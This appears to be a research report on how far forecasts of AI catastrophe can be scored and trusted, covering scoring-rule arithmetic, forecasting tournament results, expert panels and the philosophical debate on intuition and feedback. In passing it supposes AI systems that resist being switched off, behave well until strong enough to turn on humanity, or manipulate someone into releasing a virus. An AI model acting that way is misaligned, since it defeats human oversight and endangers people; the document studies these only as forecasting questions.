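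A reference class is a set of similar past cases from which people estimate the probability of a new one. An insurer who wants to know how likely a driver is to crash looks at other drivers in the same city. The choice of class is always partly a judgment, and for car accidents it might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't tell from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that the difference from car accidents is one of degree. Tetlock has pointed out that Greece leaving the euro might look unique and still belong with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan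 and Kapoor think extinction by AI is much further from any precedent than a Greek exit would be.

Theory can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroid impacts. No one has lived through an impact that caused a global catastrophe, or practised predicting one. But people have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests and a few assumptions from physics to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. Both estimates rely on feedback from smaller events. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Some models assume that a human-level system will need about as many computations as a brain, but this assumption is much less certain than the asteroid physics and doesn't address loss of control.

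That leaves the forecaster's judgment, and a sceptic would want to see a track record before trusting it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe three obstacles to getting one:

- **Dissimilarity.** Somebody who has called many elections correctly, and then announces without evidence that aliens will land within a year, has not given anyone a reason to expect aliens. Skill at elections may not carry over.
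- **Rarity.** Forecasters get few chances to show whether they can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, and scores may barely register the difference.
- **Delay.** Long-term forecasts take too long to score.

### Two forecasters and a 1% floor

Narayanan and Kapoor support the point about rarity with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and announces it. Forecaster G also knows it but never announces less than 1%, even for an event whose true probability is 0.001%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or around a trillion with the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of a better record than G. They conclude that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "empirically undetectable".

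Their answer depends on F and G forecasting *different* events. Across all events, F's average logarithmic score is better than G's by only about 0.000025. Individual scores vary far more, with a variance of about 0.1 by their estimate, because some events are easy to forecast and some forecasters are lucky. The noise in the comparison shrinks to the size of the gap only after about 0.1/0.000025² = 160 million forecasts, which matches their figure.

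Forecasts can instead be compared on the same cases, just as two clerks who want to know who guesses weights better should guess the same parcels. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) compare earthquake forecasts this way in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*. They divide a region into cells, score both forecasts on every cell and look at the difference. When the uncertainty around the average difference is too large, they express no preference.

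The following figures are this report's own arithmetic. Take an event with a true probability *p* below 1%. F announces *p* and G announces 0.01, so under the logarithmic rule F's lead over G is

ln((1 − *p*)/0.99) if the event does not happen, and
ln(*p*/0.01) if it does.

With *p* = 0.5%, F gains 0.005 when nothing happens and loses 0.69 when the event occurs. F's expected lead is

*p* ln(*p*/0.01) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/0.99).

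Averaged over every *p* from 0 to 1%, the first part comes to about −0.0025 and the second to about +0.0050, so F leads by about 0.0025 per event. The average squared lead also happens to be about 0.0025, which makes the standard deviation about √0.0025 = 0.05. After *N* events F's total lead has a mean of 0.0025*N* and a standard deviation of 0.05√*N*. If the total follows a normal curve, F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

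0.0025*N* = 1.645 × 0.05√*N*, so √*N* ≈ 32.9 and *N* ≈ 1,100.

If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%. F and G agree on all the others, so distinguishing them takes a hundred times as many events, or about 110,000. The same method works for the Brier score.

| How F and G are compared | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
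| Different events (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Same events, any probability | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| Same events, all below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The normal curve is a rough approximation here, because only five or six of the 1,100 rare events would happen. F would gain about 5.5 points from the events that didn't happen and lose about 2.75 on the few that did. Treating the number of occurrences as random gives F about a 93% chance of being ahead after 1,100 events. F would need about 1,400 events to reach 95%, which is still tens of thousands of times fewer than a hundred million.

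Large errors are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a forecaster who gives 1% to events whose true probability is one in a million. Suppose the forecaster does this for 300 unrelated events. If the 1% were correct, about three of them should happen, and the chance that none would is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a few hundred cases are enough, in principle, to detect an error of this size.

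Rare events need a separate score, because an average over all questions can hide skill at forecasting them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a set of 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. Someone who forecasts all the rare events perfectly but learns nothing about the coin flips gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. Someone who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips gets about 0.1, which is a better score. But an evaluator who scores only the disasters that happened will reward whoever gives disasters the highest probabilities, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) concludes that the only remedy is to count all the available cases. Selecting every question to which G gave 1%, before anyone knows the outcomes, avoids this problem.

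Eleven hundred questions is a large but reasonable number. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), people with AI help typically needed about 6 to 12 minutes to find out how a question had turned out, so checking all of them would take between 110 and 220 hours. It would be harder to find 1,100 rare events that don't all depend on the same war or market crash.

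Very small probabilities are still hard to test because the events are so rare. It takes more events to expose a lower floor, and if G never went below one in ten thousand, it would take about 110,000 events that rare. But much of the disagreement about AI is over larger differences. Suppose the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups disagreed about 14 unrelated catastrophes as they did about AI, at 20% against 0.12%, and none of the catastrophes happened. If 20% were right for each, the chance that none would happen would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. Fourteen such cases would help a good deal in deciding between the two forecasts, but AI is only one case.

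### Questions that resist scoring

Better arithmetic does not help with the problem that transformative AI is unlike the events forecasters have practised on. A forecaster could be excellent at estimating the risk of dam failures, coups and bank runs and still have no idea whether people can control a superintelligent system. The delay in feedback is a little easier to address. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, so they can be scored before the event. It has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But if everyone in the group shares a mistake, they can score well by predicting one another's mistaken answers.

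Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, adds several practical difficulties in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. One is that forecasters who predict no change do well until a change happens. Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. It will take 50 years on average to occur, and until it does, people who say 0% will have a better record than people who correctly say 2%. If it happens in the fiftieth year, their total Brier scores will still hardly differ, at 0.98 for the correct forecaster and 1 for the complacent one. The complacent forecaster would receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule, but only after the catastrophe, too late to be a useful warning.

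Vague terms are also a problem. A colleague of Sempere's knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" that forecasters had used. Even automation is hard to count, because companies may sell something that replaces an existing job rather than automate it, much as portable music players offered an alternative to concert halls without automating them.

Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. If forecasters announce that a risk is high, people may act to reduce it, and when nothing happens nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the precautions worked. Asking for the probability if nobody acts makes the question clearer, but nobody can score the answer once someone has acted. Bets can also be a weak incentive for accuracy, since a person who bets that AI will bring unimaginable wealth will collect when the winnings matter least to them.

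Sempere also complains that some people worried about AI hold views that can't be tested until it is too late. They expect AI systems to behave well until the systems are strong enough to turn on humanity, and their opinions about the next few years aren't strong enough to bet on. A long public debate in late 2021 with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for such warnings, didn't lead to a series of large bets. Feedback also doesn't help much when nobody has thought of the right possibility, because scoring can help forecasters shift probability between the scenarios they have considered but can't supply one they missed. Sempere points out that observers in general failed to predict the rise of large language models.

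### How much feedback each kind of judgment gets

Forecasters make claims about dates, probabilities of catastrophe, conditionals and possibilities, and these differ a good deal in how often reality can correct them.

Conditional claims can get the most feedback. If somebody claims that systems trained in a certain way tend to resist being switched off, researchers can train such systems, test them, and repeat the experiment a week later with one detail changed. This gives them quick, repeated feedback. But the results may not carry over to systems so capable that people may be unable to study them or shut them down. If the claim is only about those systems, the experiments are practice on a related task.

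Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can get some feedback, because AI passes many milestones on the way to transforming the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that predicting such milestones well is some evidence that a forecaster can predict the next ones. Researchers surveyed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave several milestones at least even odds of arriving by 2028, and people have already begun to grade individual forecasts that came due sooner, as in *2025 in ai predictions*. But a milestone clear enough to score may not mean much for the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on a forecasting site about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, which forecasters gave a 96% chance. The question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the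 estimate but thought it had little bearing on whether AI would replace workers.

Date forecasts also get some feedback from logic before any date arrives. The surveys of AI researchers ask when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and when they will be able to do every *occupation*. An occupation is arguably just a complicated task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should come no later. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* sets out the years by which respondents saw a 50% chance:

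| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The order is the wrong way round by about 70 to 100 years. We can tell before 2047 that either at least one column is badly off or the respondents understood the questions differently from the people who wrote them. Until transformative AI itself arrives, time can only expose forecasts that were too early. A forecast of 2030 will look bad in 2031 if the economy is much the same, but a forecast of 2100 could still be right.

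Claims about what is possible get lopsided feedback, because one success proves that something can be done but no number of failures proves that it can't. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said, of a plane that held ten people, that nobody would ever build a bigger one. A single larger plane proved him wrong. Thomas Larsen claims that a superintelligent system could trick somebody into releasing a deadly virus, and nobody wants to see the event that would prove him right. Armstrong and Sotala recommend looking for a smaller, testable claim inside a big one. For example, researchers could check whether today's systems can talk a volunteer into breaking a harmless laboratory rule. A success would support one part of Larsen's story, but it would leave open whether anyone could make the virus.

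Probabilities of catastrophe get the least feedback. Hubinger's 10% depends partly on whether sufficiently powerful AI will exist within the decade, and forecasters can practise on that, imperfectly, by predicting milestones and checking which ones arrive on time. To estimate the chance that such AI would then kill everyone, they have experiments on weaker systems and incidents such as the summer's hacking attack. These may reveal dangerous tendencies, but they give forecasters no way to convert those tendencies into a probability of extinction. A forecaster could therefore become very good at predicting when AI will be able to do a given job and still be guessing about how likely it is to kill everyone.

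## Does accuracy on near-term AI questions show whom to trust on long-term ones?

Forecasters already know the answers to some questions about AI, such as how well language models would do in certain exams. If the people who did best on those questions also tended to agree about the long-term danger, an outsider would have a reason to listen to them, even though nobody can score the long-term forecasts yet. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen examines when success in one field is a reason to trust people in another.

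### Testing one field through another

Nguyen asks how a novice can choose between people who all claim to be experts. In some fields, novices can easily judge the results. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target, and planes rarely crash, which is a good reason to trust aeronautical engineers even if you can't follow their work. But novices can't judge the results in a field like number theory, where Nguyen can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage.

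A novice may still be able to check such a field through its connection with another. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and everyone can see that reactors run and bombs explode. The philosopher Philip Kitcher called this "indirect calibration". Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if it has neither a test that outsiders can understand nor a link to a field that has one, so that only experts can recognise other experts. He considers morality and aesthetics the most likely examples.

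On a cognitive island, people have to use their own judgment of the subject to choose an adviser. A person with a fairly reliable moral sense may choose a good moral adviser, while a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose one who makes him worse. A flaw in someone's judgment affects which experts seem trustworthy, and those experts then reinforce the flaw. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen without laziness or bad faith.

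Forecasts about transformative AI are less isolated than moral judgments, because in 2060 anyone will be able to see whether AI has transformed the economy. Until then, an outsider is in much the same position as someone on an island. Nguyen allows for intermediate cases, which he calls cognitive swamps, where tests exist but are so hard to reach that the field works like an island for a while. High-end finance before the mortgage crash may have been one.

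A correct forecast on a near-term AI question supports the forecaster's view of a long-term one, such as extinction, only if some of the same beliefs produced both. A working reactor is evidence for particle physics because engineers used the physics to design it, and the reactor would probably have failed if the physics had been badly wrong. In the same way, a forecaster who predicts high exam scores for next year's AI systems from a general theory about where AI is heading is testing that theory. If he only extended a line through the last five scores, his success is almost no evidence that he is right about superintelligence.

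### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected short-term and long-term forecasts from the same people. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the proposal behind it, called for tournaments that would hold people strictly accountable for short-term accuracy while testing new ways to advance long-term debates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats.

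The tournament had four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters and specialists first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the merged groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that participants could win prizes for good written rationales. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring.

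The two groups were furthest apart on AI. "Catastrophe" here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that it reduces the human population below 5,000.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

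*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The format may be part of the reason. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback, having forgotten most of the question by the time it came. Another doubted that comment threads could ever settle such complicated matters. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

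Karger and colleagues suggest that the forecasters didn't move toward each other because they were looking for evidence that they were right instead of weighing it carefully, which people do more freely when no result is likely to embarrass them. In support of this, they found that those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. But somebody who thinks AI will stay fairly harmless until it becomes very powerful, and then become extremely dangerous, would also make ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones. The tournament results can't show whether the pattern came from motivated reasoning or from this view of AI.

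The specialists were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. People who rated the risk from AI as high tended to rate the risks from engineered diseases and nuclear weapons as high too, so some of the disagreement may reflect a general outlook on how dangerous the world is more than knowledge of AI.

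Estimates of probabilities this small may also depend on how people are asked for them. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, who had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities, but the organisers hadn't tested this.

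Reciprocal scoring supports the sceptics less than it first seemed to. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI specialists, though that fifth was only five people. However, Hadshar and the institute found that superforecasters scored higher than specialists because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They were no better at predicting the specialists. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may predict each other well without knowing more about the risk of extinction.

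### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the four AI results that occurred. Three are results on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

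| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. To see how much this tells us, treat each column as the forecasts of one person. Each result then favours the specialist by the ratio of the two probabilities, from about 2.2 for QuALITY to 3.7 for the Olympiad. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply:

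(21.4/9.3) × (25/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) × (8.6/2.3) ≈ 65.

That would be strong evidence that the specialist had the better expectations. But the four results are not independent, because language models improved faster than most people had expected, and this raised all four. If we count them as a single event, the evidence favours the specialist by a factor of only about two to four. Even the larger figure would concern expectations about test scores, so it can't be used to multiply anybody's probability of extinction.

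The specialists did worse on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median specialist had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, against forecasts of 0.60 million from specialists and 0.32 million from superforecasters. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. AI specialists may have understood their subject better than outsiders did. But specialists may also tend to expect a lot of progress in the technologies they study, in which case the AI specialists were more accurate because AI happened to progress a lot.

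Over all 38 questions, the two groups' accuracy differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile. So the participants had some skill that most people lack.

That skill wasn't enough for individual forecasters to beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute points out that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly.

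The success of the no-change rule makes it harder to use these scores to choose between views on extinction. Sempere's warning about forecasters who predict no change applies here, because a good record on the 38 questions may reflect only a habit of expecting little to happen.

### Reading a correlation near zero

The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants weren't noticeably more or less worried about AI than the least accurate.

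This means that neither sceptics who dismiss the danger nor specialists who worry about it can use the popular argument that the tournament's best forecasters agreed with them. But for several reasons, it doesn't show that skill at near-term forecasting is useless for long-term questions.

A score from 38 questions contains a good deal of luck, and luck hides correlations. Let *R* be the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill. If the true correlation between skill and a belief is *r*, the correlation that a researcher can expect to see is

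*r* × √*R*.

Suppose that skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores, and that more skilled forecasters are more sceptical, with a correlation of 0.4. The expected correlation between accuracy scores and scepticism is then 0.4 × √0.25 = 0.2. With 80 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.22 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a study of that size would miss this real connection more often than not. These numbers are invented, but they show how a moderate relationship can fail to appear as a statistically significant result.

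Participants' scores also depended on their answers about other subjects, such as the price of hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so someone who understood AI very well could still finish in the middle. If the institute scored only the AI questions, the result would depend heavily on the single surprise about language models. The participants who expected the fastest progress would score best, whether they had good reasons or had just guessed high.

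A relationship between skill and belief that holds across the whole population could also be very weak among the tournament's participants, because their range of ability was narrow. Most had a forecasting record or specialist knowledge, and the group did not include the public, who scored much worse. Similarly, height may have little to do with points scored among professional basketball players, because teams have already turned away almost everyone short.

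More questions and more participants would help with all of this, but they would not distinguish between people who make the same short-term forecasts, because those people will get the same scores. The researchers compared the participants who were most worried about AI with those who were least worried and found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-term indicators. Only questions on which the two groups expect different things are useful for deciding which group to trust, and the tournament's first results contained few of them.

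The next set of questions will be resolved in 2030, and the groups did differ on one of them. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the specialists gave 9%. If he does say so, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one. If he doesn't, which both groups thought more likely, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to one. That would be very weak evidence about who was right. The question is also about whether such AI exists, not what it would do to people.

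### A panel that answers every month

The institute now runs a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI specialists, superforecasters and the public for new forecasts each month. The project aims to find out what these groups believe about AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see how they respond to being wrong.

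In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score that any AI would reach in 2026 on a set of very hard programming problems. The median specialist said 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five of them when earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump is therefore less dramatic than the percentages suggest, though the forecast was still much too low.

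The same thing nearly happened again in spring 2026, with forecasts of how long a software task AI can complete. METR, a research organisation, measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. The median specialist expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

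Superforecasters seem to have responded to such surprises more than specialists have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's ratings of AI's impact by 2040, given nine months apart. The ratings use a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the specialists' from 7.86 to 8.06, roughly halving the gap. On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the specialists do. For example, they expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the specialists expect this by 2030.

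The specialists and superforecasters also give similar dates for artificial general intelligence. To meet the panel's definition, a commercial system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median specialist expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

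Forecasters who notice that they underestimated the speed of AI progress and revise their forecasts are learning from feedback, which the objection says nobody can do here. So far, though, they have learned only about the speed of progress. These posts compare individual forecasts with results and don't give an overall score for the panel, although the Forecasting Research Institute says it wants to find the most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also asks the panel about AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people. The answers will allow a comparison like the tournament's, but based on many more AI questions.

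### Should anyone defer to superforecasters about AI?

In 2026, people who work on AI risk argued online about how much weight superforecasters' views on it deserve. One critic thought these views should change almost nobody's mind. A person might reasonably defer to somebody with a good record in exactly the relevant field, or somebody in a profession that selects strongly for being right, as mathematics does. They might also reasonably defer to somebody whose arguments regularly turn out to be sound, or who is honest and much more intelligent than they are. The critic thought superforecasters met none of these criteria on AI. They had repeatedly underestimated progress, and the critic had mostly heard them argue from general facts, such as how rarely a new technology has wiped anyone out, which ignore what makes superintelligent AI unusual.

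Others agreed from experience. A former employee of a forecasting site had questioned many superforecasters and found that they often neither knew the arguments for extreme danger nor wanted to discuss them. Another participant thought it mattered less how far ahead a forecast looked than how specialised its subject was. Nobody would ask a superforecaster for the best chess move, and it is unclear whether the future of AI is more like chess or geopolitics.

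The defenders accepted that the record on benchmarks counted against superforecasters but questioned how much. The effects of AI will depend on what the systems can do, how quickly businesses adopt them, and how they are regulated, and no specialist has a proven record on all three. Even if nobody is clearly an expert, the combined view of many fairly independent people may still be a better guide than each person's own theory. One defender also thought the critic's reasoning was partly circular, because the critic used a particular view of AI to decide that people who rejected that view argued badly.

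The critic replied that there is nothing wrong with judging whether someone's arguments are correct, and that this has to rely on one's own understanding. That is true, but it is also how Nguyen's runaway echo chamber begins. If the critic misunderstands AI in some important way, superforecasters who see the mistake will seem ignorant to the critic, and specialists who share it will seem reliable. The defenders face the same danger, because a person who already thinks AI will be a fairly normal technology will find superforecasters' appeals to past technologies sensible. Both sides need a test that doesn't depend on either view, and the benchmark results are the nearest thing they have.

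Those results are a reason not to defer to the superforecasters who answered in 2022 on how fast AI will improve, but they don't apply to superforecasters in general. The evidence about forecasting records is also mixed. A commenter on the institute's 2023 announcement notes that some of the strongest performers in a different forecasting contest, including the group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster does. The commenter admits that this sample is small and badly confounded.

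The benchmark results are much weaker evidence about extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. When asked instead to suppose a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%, the superforecasters gave a median of 1% and the specialists 3%. So even if the superforecasters had been completely wrong about the speed of AI and had fully corrected that mistake, they would still have put the risk at between a sixth and a third of the specialists' figure. The remaining disagreement is about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it, and none of the four AI results the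 institute scored tested either group on that.

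## How did philosophers answer the same objection to their own judgments?

Philosophers who ask what justice requires, or what it takes to know something, don't get the kind of feedback AI forecasters get when they eventually learn whether a machine has won a gold medal in mathematics. Since about 2010, philosophers have debated whether this lack of feedback disqualifies their judgments. The argument they are debating has nearly the same steps as the objection to judgments about transformative AI.

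### The expertise defence

Philosophers often test a theory by imagining a case and asking what seems true of it. In the best-known case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. If diverting the trolley seems plainly right but a moral theory forbids it, that counts against the theory. Philosophers call this kind of immediate judgment about a case an intuition.

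In the early 2000s, experimental philosophers began putting such cases to ordinary people, often students. Rini reports in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that people's verdicts shifted with the order in which they read the cases, and with whether they imagined themselves or somebody else at the switch. Neither should affect what is right, so a theory that rests on such verdicts may be distorted too.

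Many philosophers replied that these people had no training, an argument that became known as the expertise defence. We don't distrust mathematicians just because the public has poor intuitions about infinite series. Similarly, a philosopher who has studied hypothetical cases for years may be better than an untrained person at spotting an ambiguity or telling which details matter. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a global survey of philosophers, reports that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training helps people acquire it. Their confidence is weak evidence, though, because Kahneman also felt sure of his assessments of officer candidates, which were worthless.

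### The argument from missing feedback

Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* that the defence depends on a factual claim about what training does. They compared philosophy with the professions that psychologists had studied. Chess players, meteorologists and livestock judges become skilled because they see a vast number of easy and hard cases and get quick, clear feedback on each one. Philosophers get nothing like this. For example, a student whose verdict on a trolley case differs from everyone else's learns that it is unusual, but not whether it is wrong.

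Weinberg and his co-authors considered three things philosophical expertise might consist of: better concepts for sorting cases, mastery of established theories, and practical know-how with hypotheticals. They found no good reason to think any of these would protect philosophers from the mistakes lay people make. They concluded that the expertise defence had no evidence behind it and that philosophers should stop using it.

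Steve Clarke drew a stronger conclusion in 2013. Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, quotes his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In every field examined where professionals have acquired accurate intuitions, clear, reliable and timely feedback is available.
2. Philosophers can't get such feedback on their intuitions.
3. So it is very unlikely that philosophers have developed accurate intuitions.

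A nurse who senses that a patient is about to have a heart attack will soon know whether she was right, but a philosopher can't check a judgment about what knowledge is in the same way. Replacing "philosophers" with "people who judge transformative AI" in Clarke's argument gives something close to the first three steps of the objection. But Clarke concludes only that accurate intuitions are very unlikely, because he is generalising from the fields that psychologists have examined to one that they haven't. His argument is therefore only as strong as the resemblance between those fields and philosophy.

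### Is philosophy like picking stocks?

Bach thinks philosophers' judgments don't much resemble the ones psychologists studied when they linked skill to feedback. Those psychologists mostly studied people who predict events, intervene in them or sort cases into fixed categories. Feedback helps a nurse predict heart attacks because the heart attack either happens or doesn't. Philosophers who disagree about what knowledge is aren't predicting different events. Similarly, people who believe that all human motives are ultimately selfish can accept that soldiers sometimes throw themselves on grenades, but they explain it differently.

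Bach's objection to Clarke is fair, but it offers little support to AI forecasters, because Bach does not dispute that people need plenty of feedback to become good at prediction. A date for transformative AI is a prediction, and so is Hubinger's 10%. The objection could help someone who makes a more conceptual claim, such as one about what it would mean for an AI system to have a goal.

This reply also leaves open whether philosophers are good at philosophy. If philosophy is too unlike stockbroking for us to infer that they are bad at it, it may also be too unlike livestock judging for us to infer that practice makes them good. Bach therefore adds that experts on some tasks in the same psychological studies became reliable without depending mainly on direct feedback, and that these tasks are more like philosophical theorising. If he is right, feedback is only one way to acquire skill, and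 Clarke would have to show that philosophers lack the others too.

Bach's remaining objection is weaker. He argues that psychologists usually judged experts against simple formulas, which makes little sense in philosophy, where nobody has a formula for what morality demands. A clinician could indeed lose to a formula and still be better than a novice. But Bach himself quotes a review in which Camerer and Johnson conclude that knowledgeable experts predict no better than "novices and simple models", and philosophers can be compared with novices too.

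### Who has to prove what?

Timothy Williamson, a prominent defender of thought experiments, replied to Weinberg and colleagues in 2011 that the burden of proof was on them. Mizrahi quotes him in *Three Arguments against the Expertise Defense*. Williamson argued that if untrained people do badly at a task characteristic of some discipline, we may not assume that trained people do badly too without specific evidence that the training makes no substantial difference. He thought Weinberg and colleagues had offered only "a few vague and casual claims" about philosophical training.

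He also thought philosophers had "about two and a half" of three things that help to produce expertise: repeated practice with fast and accurate feedback, breaking a task into parts, and using external aids. Andow (2018), in *Why Don't Philosophers Do Their Intuition Practice?*, questions this kind of view. If training makes philosophers' intuitions more reliable, practice should improve them further. Philosophers who believed this would presumably practise their intuitions, as pianists practise scales, but Andow bets that philosophers don't.

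Williamson is right that bad results from students don't show that professors would do badly. But his rule gives no reason to think that professors do well. If no one has tested them, the reasonable conclusion is that we don't know how well they do. We might find out by testing them, but not by arguing about the burden of proof.

### Trolleys, diseases and sharks

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order shifted all three groups' verdicts by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

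In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tried to find conditions under which philosophers would do better. Their online experiment included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two cases about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. One was Switch, in which somebody diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which somebody shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, or Drop, in which somebody pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

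The average rating for Switch was 3.2 (slightly good) when people read it first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they read it second. Ratings for Push and Drop changed less, so people were more likely to give both acts the same rating if they had read Switch second.

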